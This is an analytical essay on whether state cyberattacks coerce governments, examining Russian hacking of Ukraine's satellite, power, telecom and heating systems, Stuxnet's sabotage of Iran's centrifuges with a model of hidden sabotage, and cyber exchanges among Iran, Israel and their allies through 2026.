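Early on the day of the invasion, hackers disabled modems on Viasat's satellite network. They cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Customers had to replace the disabled modems. Operators in Germany lost their remote connection to about 6,000 wind turbines, though the turbines kept running. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) estimates that the operation took more than a year to prepare.

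In March, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", which many people took to mean the army's communications. He corrected them that September in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*. He said the army relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links only as a backup. Some readers objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it had too little Viasat equipment for the hack to matter much, and mobile networks never went down. EuRepoC (2023), a European project that tracks cyber incidents, also judged the effect on the army and police to be limited.

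Another attack, in March 2022, hit Ukrtelecom, a major internet provider, and cut off more than 80 percent of its customers for almost 24 hours. The hackers prepared it in about a month because they had the login details of an employee in occupied territory. Maschmeyer doubts that the employee gave up the details willingly.

Sandworm's first wartime attempt to cause a blackout failed. The group planned to shut down substations on 8 April 2022 in a part of the grid that served 2 million people. Foreign partners warned Ukraine shortly beforehand, and the security firm ESET and Microsoft helped stop the attack, according to CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* (2022). The malware was an updated version of the program behind the 2016 blackout. The American television station WHDH reported that the hackers had set it to run that Friday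 evening, when people would be getting home from work.

Ukrainian officials gave conflicting accounts of how completely the defence succeeded. In an early report, the government's computer emergency team said the hackers had temporarily switched off nine substations. Zhora's agency later said it knew of only one affected substation, where a single line may have gone idle very briefly. Zhora thought Russia wanted to support its coming offensive in the east, which would make the plan closer to brute force than to coercion.

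These were the most ambitious of many attacks. CSIS used Ukrainian government and Microsoft reports to count 47 Russian cyber incidents between 29 November 2021 and 9 May 2022. It found that incidents were 75 percent more frequent than in earlier years but less severe on average. About 57 percent of the incidents were disruptive and 21 percent were espionage. Only four targeted the military. Ukraine made no concessions during the period.

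The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret. CSIS's older data contain only 28 Russian incidents against Ukraine between 2000 and 2020, so 47 in less than six months implies a rise in the monthly rate far steeper than 75 percent. The two counts also draw on different sources, and both miss undisclosed attacks. CSIS's finding that severity fell is more useful, and Maschmeyer's account supports it. By mid-2024 Russian hackers had used more than 20 different wipers against Ukraine, most of them fairly simple, and none had spread out of control as NotPetya did. CSIS could not tell whether severity fell because the hackers attempted less damaging attacks or because Ukraine defended itself better.

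### The blackout of 10 October 2022

Six months after the failed attempt, Sandworm probably did cut off some electricity. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant investigated at an unnamed Ukrainian infrastructure organisation. On 10 October 2022 the hackers likely opened circuit breakers at the organisation's substations, and an unplanned power cut followed. Maschmeyer dates the operation to September, but Mandiant mentions 23 September only as the date on one of the attackers' files.

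On 10 October Russia also began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine, including in the city where the organisation was located. A power grid has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, so when missiles destroy plants or lines, the imbalance can cut off power in places that no missile hit. The hackers, the missiles or both could have caused a substation to lose power that day. Zhora, who took part in the investigation, told Maschmeyer that it was unclear which had caused the outage.

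The surviving evidence does not settle what effect the hack had. Mandiant could not recover the hackers' commands. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) places the power cut before the widespread strikes, while Mandiant says only that the two coincided. Even if the hackers struck first, we would not know how long the power would have stayed off without the missiles. The strikes cut electricity to millions of people, and Maschmeyer concludes that any effect of the hack was too small to measure by comparison. A Ukrainian minister who considered giving in that week would have done so because of the missiles.

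The operation was still a technical advance. The hackers may have developed the part that affected operational technology in only two months, compared with 19 months for the 2015 blackout. One Mandiant analyst said the attack marked a "new era" in cyber conflict. Maschmeyer disagrees, partly because Sandworm had spent years learning about the same control software. Mandiant thinks the hackers may have been ready three weeks early and waited for the missile strikes, but it found too little evidence to establish a link. Two days after the power cut, the hackers wiped the organisation's office computers but not the control system, even though wiping it would have helped hide their tracks, which suggests they had trouble coordinating even among themselves.

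### Kyivstar, Lviv and later attacks

Perhaps the most disruptive cyberattack of the war hit a mobile phone network rather than the power grid. On 12 December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers and PCs at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million users lost service. The company had restored all services by 20 December. Illia Vitiuk, head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024) that some cash machines stopped working, air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions, and people queued to buy other companies' SIM cards. About 1.1 million Ukrainians lived in places that no other operator served.

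Vitiuk was "pretty sure" that Sandworm was responsible. He thought the hackers wanted to deliver a psychological blow and gather intelligence. They had been inside the network since at least May, and the SBU believed they could have located phones and intercepted text messages, but they gave up that access when they destroyed the network. They gained little militarily, because the army did not depend on Kyivstar and Russia launched no major missile or drone attack while the phones were down.

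The attack began while President Volodymyr Zelensky was in Washington asking for aid, so it might have been a political signal. Vitiuk could not explain the date but offered another theory: "Maybe some colonel wanted to become a general." Wilde likewise suspects that the GRU needed to be seen doing something for the war effort.

In January 2024, hackers interrupted heating in the western city of Lviv in sub-zero weather. Dragos says the affected company heated more than 600 apartment buildings and that repairs took almost two days. The SBU told The Record that more than 600 "households" had lost heat, which would make the attack far smaller. The difference may come from translation, since the same Ukrainian word can mean a house or an apartment block. Trout Software, a security vendor, reports a conflicting account in which the attack affected only 324 heating units, all working again within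 13 hours.

Hackers have continued to cause smaller disruptions. In March 2025 they knocked out the Ukrainian railways' online ticketing system, causing long queues at stations (Schwartz 2025, *Ukrainian defenders report rise in Russian cyberattacks*). ESET found that Sandworm also regularly used data-wiping malware that year. SecurityWeek reports that the targets included grain companies, which ESET saw as an attempt to weaken Ukraine's war economy.

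Some intrusions may help Russia aim its missiles. Ukraine's computer emergency team noticed that Sandworm's attacks in 2025 tended to occur in the same regions as physical strikes, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian cyber operations in Ukraine intensify and shift tactics in H1 2025*. Tkachuk, a Ukrainian official quoted by The Record, said hackers break in before a strike to help calibrate it and afterwards to assess the damage. She added that Russia regards missiles as "a much easier way to destroy infrastructure".

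Disruptive hacking now plays a small part in attacks on Ukraine's energy system. For example, on 2 December 2026 pro-Russian hackers replaced the homepage of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image, according to *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026). Residents relied on the website to cope with long power cuts, which missiles and drones had caused.

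### Missiles and drones

*The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Russia has renewed its strikes on Ukraine's energy system every autumn since October 2022. In September 2024 the International Energy Agency estimated that Ukraine had lost more than two thirds of its pre-war generating capacity to destruction, damage or occupation. No known cyberattack has destroyed a Ukrainian power station.

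In January 2026, more than a million people in Kyiv had no electricity while the temperature fell to −18 °C or lower, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026) reported. The mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said that power and heat supplies were worse than at any time since the invasion. A strike on 20 January cut off heating to 5,635 high-rise apartment buildings, and 4,000 of them were still without it the next day (*Klitschko says nearly 3,000 residential buildings in Kyiv remain without heating*). Crews had reduced the number to 1,940 by 23 January, when the mayor urged people to leave the city (Kyiv Independent's *Fewer than 20% of Kyiv's apartment buildings remain without heating*). As many as 600,000 may already have left, DW reported. Even by Dragos' count of the buildings affected by the Lviv hack, this one strike affected about ten times as many.

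The strikes grew heavier again in autumn 2026. An attack on 13 October significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. On 8 November another 600,000 lost power in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*. *Як Росія намагається зруйнувати енергосистему України* (Holovinskyi, Harasym and Lytvynov, 2026) maps the strikes from August to October and finds that Russia was hitting substations and power lines more often and trying to cut Kyiv off from the rest of the grid. By 4 December the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outages to most of Ukraine's regions.

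Missiles do more lasting harm than hackers because they destroy equipment. Engineers ended the blackouts that hackers caused in 2015 and 2016 within hours because the breakers still worked, but when a missile destroys a transformer, they have to find and install a replacement. Russia can then hit the same site again. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's energy minister, Russia also targets repair crews. Hackers usually find it harder to repeat an attack because defenders who discover them can shut them out.

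### Whether either campaign changed Ukrainian policy

Russia made the purpose of the missile strikes fairly clear. In November 2022 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. The strikes also did enormous harm, while most of the cyberattacks did far less and came with no demand.

Ukraine has softened its terms for ending the fighting since 2022, but not enough for Russia to stop. In November 2022, a month into the strikes, Zelensky presented a peace plan that required Russia to withdraw from all Ukrainian territory. By 2026 Kyiv was offering to stop fighting along the current front line, which would leave Russian troops in the areas they had occupied. *The winter war* (Popova, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, rejected this offer again on 23 September.

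Battlefield setbacks and American pressure were probably bigger reasons for the change than the energy strikes. Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive retook little land, and Russian troops advanced in the following years. The United States also pressed Kyiv to negotiate. In March 2025 Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing, and about a week later Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. By then Russia had been striking the grid for more than two years without getting Kyiv to agree to anything similar. The strikes may still have added to the pressure, since they made a long war more expensive for Ukraine and its allies.

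In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, more than 80 percent of respondents rejected any territorial concessions in 2022, including in December, after two months of strikes on the grid. The share had fallen to about half by the end of 2024. Much of that decline came after the failed counteroffensive and during a long delay in American aid. Power cuts may have contributed, but if they were the main cause, opinion should have started to shift in the first winter. More than half of respondents in the institute's 2025 polls still said they would endure the war for as long as necessary.

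It is even harder to find a political effect of the cyberattacks. Ukraine did not change course after the Kyivstar outage, and its government had far worse problems than a week of disrupted phone service. But the missile campaign suggests that greater damage alone would not have made the cyberattacks succeed. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that coercion of every kind often fails, and Russia was asking for concessions that many Ukrainians saw as a threat to their country's survival. Wilde cites Pape's study of bombing and a 1994 thesis by the American air strategist Thomas Griffith, who found that bombing electrical grids to break morale could even hurt the attacker's own aims.

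### Military success or backfire

Cyberattacks can also help an army without winning concessions. The NATO analysts David Cattler and Daniel Black, quoted by CSIS, called cyber operations "Russia's biggest military success to date" in the war. NATO researchers also argued that attacks on command centres, logistics and emergency services fitted a plan to spread confusion and win quickly. These claims are about military usefulness, so Ukraine's refusal to yield does not refute them.

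The Viasat hack is probably the best evidence for Cattler and Black's claim that cyber operations were Russia's biggest success to date in the war. The hackers struck as the invasion began, and CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* records that American, British and EU statements linked the attack to Russia's military operation. But Cattler and Black were writing in spring 2022, before Zhora explained that Ukraine's army had other ways to communicate. Russia's ground assault on Kyiv had also just failed, so even a modest success could have been its biggest. CSIS found no material effect of cyber operations on the battlefield.

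Wilde argues that the cyber campaign backfired by strengthening Ukrainians' resolve and encouraging Western governments and technology companies to help them. The help was valuable. Amazon, for example, sent suitcase-sized drives on which Ukraine could back up critical data. But most of this aid was a response to the invasion, and companies might have offered it even without the data-wiping malware.

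Cyberattacks also probably did little to strengthen Ukrainians' resolve if they were too minor to break it. Wilde himself finds it hard to imagine a cyberattack as traumatic as the war's casualties, displacement and ruined cities.

His argument works better for Ukraine's cyber defences. Maschmeyer thinks the most visible cumulative effect of a decade of Russian hacking may be the skills of Ukraine's defenders. Those who stopped the April 2022 attack on the grid had been studying Sandworm's methods since 2015.

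## Stuxnet and Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet broke Iranian centrifuges several years before the attacks on Ukraine's grid, which cut power for a few hours. Its makers, identified in most accounts as the United States and Israel, hoped Iran would never realise it had been attacked. That secrecy makes the operation brute force rather than coercion. Some scholars nevertheless think it helped bring Iran to the negotiating table, so its effect on the talks should be assessed separately from its effect on the centrifuges.

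### How the sabotage worked

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that operators can draw off the slightly lighter atoms that reactors and bombs need. The plant at Natanz ran thousands of centrifuges, connected in groups of 164 called cascades. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes how Stuxnet made the machines spin too fast for about fifteen minutes, let them run normally for almost a month, and then slowed them down for just under an hour. The changes of speed could shake a centrifuge apart. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reports that the control room meanwhile displayed readings Stuxnet had recorded weeks earlier, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

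Stuxnet's damage could pass for ordinary breakdowns because Iran's centrifuges often broke anyway. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored Natanz, said that up to 10 percent failed in a normal year. The rate under Stuxnet may have exceeded 20 percent, according to *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025). If all the machines had failed at once, Iran would have looked for a saboteur. One participant in the operation said, "The idea was to string it out as long as possible." Iranian managers shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists. An analysis quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) estimates that hiding the attack accounted for more than half of the development cost.

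Secrecy also suited President George W. Bush. He was reluctant to support an Israeli air strike or to rely on diplomacy alone, and had asked his staff for a third option. As long as Iran blamed the failures on its own bad engineering, it had no reason to retaliate.

### Centrifuges and uranium before and after

The IAEA regularly reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz, how many were enriching uranium and how much enriched uranium they had produced. The table draws on five of its reports, all titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, from June 2009, November 2009, February 2010, November 2010 and November 2013. The number of centrifuges enriching in 2013 comes from USIP's *UN Report*. The last column gives the weight of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that comes out of the centrifuges.

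| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Total produced since 2007 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 7,221 | 4,920 | 1,339 |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 |
| January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 |
| November 2013 | 15,420 | about 8,700 | 10,357 |

The number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell by almost a quarter between May 2009 and January 2010, and had not quite recovered by November 2010. But production rose from an estimated 85 kilograms a month between June and October 2009 to about 124 a month between February and October 2010. Albright and his colleagues point out that this was still far less than the centrifuges' designers had intended, and that the plant used more raw gas per kilogram after February 2010. They could not tell whether Stuxnet was the reason.

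The often-repeated figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues, who inferred that Iran had replaced about that many, presumably because they had broken. The IAEA reported only that Iran had disconnected some of the centrifuges in 11 cascades, which could hold 1,804 machines in all. Even at the normal failure rate, the plant would have lost around 200 centrifuges in three months.

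There is good evidence that Stuxnet caused at least some of the losses. The speed that the malware treated as normal matched that of Iran's centrifuges, and the highest speed it commanded was close to the rotors' breaking point. But Albright and his colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet targeted, and they thought separate safety systems might have saved some machines. Poor manufacturing could also have caused the failures, though it would not explain why the centrifuges had run for months before they broke.

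Iranian officials contradicted each other about whether Stuxnet had done any damage. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus more than a year earlier but that Iran had caught it before it did any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Natanz had stopped enriching altogether on 16 November and had 28 cascades running again by 22 November. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) suspected that Stuxnet had caused the stoppage but had no proof. Iran may also have stopped the plant to clean its computers.

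### How much time Iran lost

The security firm Kaspersky Lab said that Stuxnet might have set Iran back by five years or more. Obama administration officials estimated 18 months to two years, while Vićić and her co-authors write that it disabled the enrichment programme for less than a year. The IAEA's figures rule out a delay to enrichment of anywhere near five years. The number of working centrifuges stopped growing for about a year and a half, then rose again. By November 2011 Natanz was running 37 cascades, up from 29 a year earlier (IAEA 2011). If Stuxnet caused the whole pause, it delayed the plant's expansion by roughly 18 months, but the stock of enriched uranium grew throughout.

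Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. She found no fall in the plant's performance, though she concedes that it might have grown faster without the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of her case, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, the attack also taught Iran to protect its nuclear sites better, and the world wrongly believed that the programme had suffered a major setback, "leaving Iran to progress quietly."

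The first of these benefits is plausible, although better security did not prevent later sabotage at Natanz. The second is hard to reconcile with the attention Iran's progress drew from other governments. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions in June 2010, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Barzashka argues convincingly that Stuxnet achieved less than people thought, but less convincingly that it left Iran better off.

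Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the operation is evidence against the idea that hacking lets weak states threaten strong ones. Building malware that could break centrifuges was complicated and uncertain, and two powerful states gained, "at best", a temporary slow-down, as the Cato Institute quotes him. He concludes that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that they appeal most when states are deterred from using open force. Bush's search for a third option fits the second point well. Lindsay later came to see Stuxnet as one part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to the Hertie School in Berlin. On that view, a short delay could still matter if other operations added to it, but it would be even harder to tell what Stuxnet itself achieved.

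### From the talks of 2009 to the 2015 agreement

Iran knew that its opponents wanted it to stop enriching uranium, which the Security Council had demanded since 2006 and backed with sanctions. But as long as Iran thought the centrifuges damaged by Stuxnet were failing on their own, it could not connect the failures to that demand. If Iran had suspended enrichment in 2009, it would have done so because of the sanctions, a fear of bombing or doubts about its engineers.

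In October 2009, during the sabotage, Iranian negotiators did provisionally agree to send most of the country's enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The number of working centrifuges at Natanz had been falling for months. But Iran needed the fuel, and it had another reason to appear cooperative because Western leaders had exposed its secret enrichment plant at Fordow only days earlier. Iran soon backed away from the deal. In February 2010, just after the heaviest losses at Natanz, it started enriching uranium to almost 20 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

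Talks in Geneva in December 2010 and Istanbul in January 2011 also failed, Dawn reported. Further rounds with the United States and five other powers in 2012 and early 2013 were unsuccessful, as was a separate series of ten meetings with the IAEA. Meanwhile, Iran filled Fordow with centrifuges and added nearly 1,000 at Natanz in late 2012, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Moves Forward on Nuclear Facilities*.

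Iran made its first large concession in an interim agreement in November 2013. It stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent and diluted or converted its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, in return for limited relief from sanctions. In the final agreement of July 2015, Iran gave up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium. Its opponents, who had originally demanded that enrichment stop, also made a concession by letting Iran keep about 5,000 centrifuges running.

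Sanctions explain this sequence better than sabotage does. American and European sanctions in 2012 roughly halved Iran's oil exports, and its currency lost more than half its value. Hassan Rouhani won the presidential election of June 2013 after promising to ease Iran's isolation and repair the economy. Iran installed more than 1,800 centrifuges at Natanz between May and August 2013, but only four in the three months after Rouhani took office. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013) said that the expansion of Iran's enrichment capacity had "virtually come to a halt."

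The election was only part of the explanation. American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman in July 2012 and again in March 2013, before Rouhani won. At the second meeting the Americans signalled that they might accept a small enrichment programme, which made an agreement much easier for Tehran. The first meeting took place two years after Stuxnet became public.

Vićić and her co-authors think Stuxnet mattered before Iran discovered it. They argue that Iran had shown little interest in limiting its programme before 2007, but grew more receptive once the sabotage began and entered secret contacts that were maturing by late 2010. In their view, the talks had enough momentum to continue by the time Iran found the malware. They admit that nobody can know whether the talks would have begun without Stuxnet.

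The chronology does not support these arguments very well. The IAEA records that Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 and extended the suspension in 2004, so it had been willing to accept limits before the Stuxnet attack. Talks in two successive months of the winter of 2010–11 failed. Iran negotiated seriously when it had more centrifuges than ever, which makes it less likely that it did so because it had lost faith in its engineers.

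There is no known record from 2009 or 2010 in which Iranian leaders cited the failures at Natanz as a reason to negotiate. Nor is there a known offer that they made before they knew what was causing the failures and withdrew after finding the malware. Either would be better evidence that Stuxnet pushed Iran towards negotiation.

Stuxnet may also have helped the diplomacy by giving Israel a reason to delay an attack on Iran. Barack Obama, who continued the operation, reportedly told aides that if it failed there would be "no time for sanctions and diplomacy" before an Israeli attack. If he was right, the sabotage influenced Israel, an American ally, and allowed more time for the sanctions that put pressure on Iran.

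### A model of hidden sabotage

Vićić and her co-authors present their argument as a mathematical model. The attacker openly threatens sanctions unless the target abandons a project, and can also sabotage the project in secret. The sabotage makes the target underestimate its own chance of success, so that the project no longer seems worth the sanctions. To isolate this effect, they assume that the sabotage does no physical damage.

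Let b be the project's true probability of success, V the value of success to the target and S the cost of the sanctions. Carrying on is worth bV − S on average, and giving up is worth zero. A target that knew b would give up whenever b was below S/V. If success is worth 100 and the sanctions cost 30, it would abandon projects with less than a 30 percent chance of success.

But the target has to judge b from results such as failure rates. Without sabotage, these results indicate the true value. Sabotage reduces the apparent value to b/(1 + γ), where γ measures how badly the attacker distorts the results. The target doesn't know whether its opponent is skilled enough to do this with few resources. In the case modelled, skilled attackers always use sabotage and unskilled ones never do, because it would take them too many resources. If p is the probability that the attacker is unskilled, the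 target corrects for possible sabotage by multiplying the apparent value by p + (1 − p)(1 + γ).

Suppose that sabotage halves a project's apparent chance of success (γ = 1) and that the target sees only a 20 percent risk of facing a skilled attacker (p = 0.8). A project with a true chance of 40 percent then appears to have a 20 percent chance. The target adjusts this estimate to 24 percent, which is below the 30 percent threshold for continuing, and abandons a project it should have continued. Under these assumptions, sabotage leads the target to abandon any project with a true chance below 50 percent.

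Now suppose the target has learned what its opponent can do and puts the risk of sabotage at 90 percent. It adjusts the same 20 percent estimate to 38 percent and continues the project. Sabotage now raises the point at which the target gives up only from 30 to about 32 percent. But the attacker can't safely stop, because a target that still expected sabotage would dismiss genuinely bad results and persist with projects that had as little as a 16 percent chance of success. The attacker therefore has to keep paying for sabotage that gains it almost nothing.

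The formula somewhat overstates how effective sabotage is, because it holds the target's suspicion of sabotage fixed when bad results should increase it. If all values of b are equally likely, correcting for this lowers the threshold in the first example from 50 percent to 45 percent, but it doesn't change the main conclusion.

Vićić and colleagues support the model with Iran's behaviour after it discovered Stuxnet. Iranian officials blamed Israel or spoke of sabotage after a fire at Natanz in 2020 and a blackout there in 2021. The foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said the blackout would strengthen Iran's position in talks then under way, and Iran later increased its enrichment. This fits the prediction, but a fire or a blackout is also much harder to mistake for ordinary wear than centrifuges that break one by one.

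The other example is North Korea, where many missile tests failed and Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage. He kept honouring his missile scientists and continued the programme. But it is not certain that the United States sabotaged the missiles, and North Korea might have persisted in any case.

The model explains how hidden sabotage could influence a government, but it is a poor fit for Iran's decision in 2013. Iran had known about Stuxnet for three years by then, so under the model the sabotage should have lost most of its influence. The model also assumes that the target can only continue or give up, whereas Iran traded part of a working programme for relief from sanctions.

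The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme again. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz, and bombing in 2026 targeted the same programme. After the 2025 strikes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran could not stop enriching uranium and did not want direct talks with Washington. Vićić and her co-authors suggest that Stuxnet may prove more effective than those far more destructive strikes. But they credit Stuxnet with an agreement that Iran reached under heavy sanctions and after years of bargaining, while they judge the bombing by what Iran said and did in the first months afterwards.

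## Attacks on infrastructure among Iran, Israel, the Gulf states and their allies

Two years after Stuxnet came to light, American officials blamed Iran for a destructive cyberattack of its own. Since then Iran, Israel and their allies have hit each other's oil companies, ports, waterworks, petrol stations and banks. The attackers often described their attacks as revenge and seldom said what the other side could do to prevent the next one.

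### The exchange from 2012 to 2025

The table lists the main attacks before the 2026 war. Predatory Sparrow, which claimed several of them, presents itself as an activist group, but SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* notes that press reports widely link it to Israel. The Israeli government has not confirmed this.

| Date | Target and damage | Reason the attackers gave | Attribution | What followed |
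|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Saudi Aramco: about 30,000 office computers wiped | Saudi actions in Syria, Bahrain and elsewhere | Unnamed U.S. officials blamed Iran | No known Saudi reply |
| June and August 2017 | Saudi petrochemical plant: two emergency shutdowns | None | The security firm FireEye and the U.S. government blamed a Russian state institute | U.S. sanctions in 2020 |
| April 2020 | Israeli water and sewage sites: little damage | None | Unnamed officials blamed Iran, which denied it | Attack on an Iranian port two weeks later |
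| May 2020 | Shahid Rajaee port, Iran: days of delays | None | Unnamed officials blamed Israel | Two minor attacks on Israeli water pumps in June |
| October 2021 | Iranian petrol stations: sales of subsidised fuel stopped nationwide | Hacked billboards asked Iran's supreme leader where the petrol was | Iran's civil defence chief blamed Israel and the United States | Leaks of Israelis' personal data within days |
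| June 2022 | Three Iranian steelmakers: one halted production | Iran's "aggression" | Predatory Sparrow claimed it | No clear reply |
| December 2023 | About 70 percent of Iran's petrol stations | "Aggression" by Iran and its proxies | Predatory Sparrow claimed it | No clear reply |
| June 2025 | Bank Sepah and the crypto exchange Nobitex: banking disrupted, about $90 million destroyed | Funding Iran's military and evading sanctions | Predatory Sparrow claimed both | Ceasefire a week later, after American bombing |

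The attack on Aramco resembled one that Iran had just suffered. In April 2012 a wiper hit Iran's oil ministry, and Iran disconnected its main oil export terminal from the internet. A 2013 memo by the US National Security Agency, which The Intercept later published, said Iran had learned from that attack. The malware at Aramco reached office computers, and the company kept producing oil, so CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* overstates the damage when it says that Iran "destroyed the critical infrastructure" of Aramco.

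Physical weapons did far more damage to Aramco in September 2019 than the 2012 cyberattack had. Drones and missiles struck the company's processing plant at Abqaiq and briefly cut Saudi oil output by about half. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

The Saudi government could guess what might satisfy the 2012 hackers, because they had at least stated a grievance, but it kept supporting Syria's rebels.

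The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant was potentially much more dangerous. The intruders reached the controllers that shut the plant down when pressure or temperature becomes unsafe. Their malware triggered shutdowns, apparently by mistake, which exposed the intrusion. Many observers first suspected Iran, Saudi Arabia's most obvious enemy. In 2018 FireEye traced the operation to a research institute in Moscow, and in 2022 the United States charged one of the institute's employees. If Saudi Arabia had retaliated quickly, it could well have punished the wrong country.

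In the spring of 2020 hackers attacked Israel's water system. Israel's cyber chief, Yigal Unna, said they could have caused a water shortage or put chemicals into the supply in the wrong proportions. He did not name Iran. Two weeks after the attack, computers failed at Shahid Rajaee, Iran's busiest container port, and trucks queued for miles. Unnamed officials told The Washington Post that Israel was responsible, presumably in retaliation. An Iranian port official admitted only to damage at private companies. In June hackers attacked water pumps in Israel. If Israel had meant to deter further attacks on its water system, it may not have succeeded, although nobody has publicly shown who carried out the June attack.

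The attacks on petrol stations seem better suited to punishment, because they inconvenienced millions of Iranians in a country where a fuel price rise had set off deadly protests in November 2019. President Ebrahim Raisi said the 2021 attack was meant to make people angry. Drivers queued and complained, but no comparable unrest followed. In 2023 Predatory Sparrow warned Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that playing with fire has consequences, and said it had deliberately left some stations working, which implied that it could do worse next time.

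It was less clear what Iran had to do to avoid those consequences. It could have told its allies to stop attacking Israel and ships in the Red Sea, but the Houthis in Yemen kept firing at ships through 2024, and Iran itself launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel that April.

Iranian hackers also attacked Israel's suppliers and customers. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers defaced Israeli-made controllers at several American water utilities and announced that any equipment made in Israel was a legitimate target. This implied a demand that utilities could meet by buying another brand. The US government linked the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and sanctioned six officials in February 2024, but American utilities suffered similar attacks in 2026.

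Hackers hit Bank Sepah and the crypto exchange Nobitex in the middle of the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Bank Sepah's customers had trouble withdrawing money. The hackers moved cryptocurrency from Nobitex to addresses from which nobody could recover it, giving up the chance to keep it or ransom it. It is hard to credit them with any part of Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire on 24 June, because American aircraft had bombed its nuclear sites two days earlier and Israel had been bombing the country for eleven days.

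### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a new air war against Iran. Before the first strikes, their hackers reportedly disrupted Iran's command networks and sensors. The Associated Press reported that Israel had also used access to Iranian surveillance cameras to track senior leaders, though SentinelOne notes that no technical evidence is public. These operations were brute force, meant to make the bombing easier.

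CSIS interprets Israel's reported hack of BadeSaba, a popular prayer app, as an attempt to reach the Iranian public directly and encourage dissent. There is no sign that the hack changed what Iran's government did.

Iran's traffic with the global internet fell to about 1 percent of normal, and the shutdown lasted 88 days. CSIS could not say whether Iran, Israel or the United States had caused it. The shutdown hampered Iran's own hackers, who had probably also lost equipment and commanders to air strikes. CSIS found less Iranian cyber activity than might have been expected, and thought that activity was unlikely to change the course of the war.

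The best-known attack linked to Iran hit the American medical technology company Stryker on 11 March. Stryker confirmed that it disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping worldwide. A group called Handala claimed responsibility, though Stryker never publicly blamed it. The U.S. Department of Justice later said that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website where the claim appeared. CSIS mentions tens of thousands of wiped devices, but SentinelOne treats the attackers' figures as unconfirmed.

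SentinelOne sees claims of this kind as part of the attack. Handala publishes stolen files, countdowns and people's personal details while the victim is still working out what happened, which can cause fear out of proportion to the damage. American authorities seized four websites belonging to Handala and related groups in March, but Handala soon set up new ones.

On 7 April six American agencies, including the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were interfering with industrial controllers connected to the internet. The victims included government facilities, water utilities and energy companies. Some had their operations interrupted and lost money. SentinelOne calls the warning the strongest public evidence of Iranian-linked attacks on American operational technology during the war.

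The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire the next day. The timing is weak evidence of the hackers' influence, because Pakistan had been mediating and Iran had rejected one draft and sent back its own ten-point plan. SentinelOne mentions no demand connected with either Stryker or the controllers.

Cyberattacks continued during the ceasefire. On 14 June an attack on a shared communications provider disrupted four Iranian banks, according to the Iranian authorities, and on 23 June another stopped card payments at three of them. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Predatory Sparrow is an obvious suspect because it claimed the earlier attack on Bank Sepah, but it did not claim these attacks or publish evidence.

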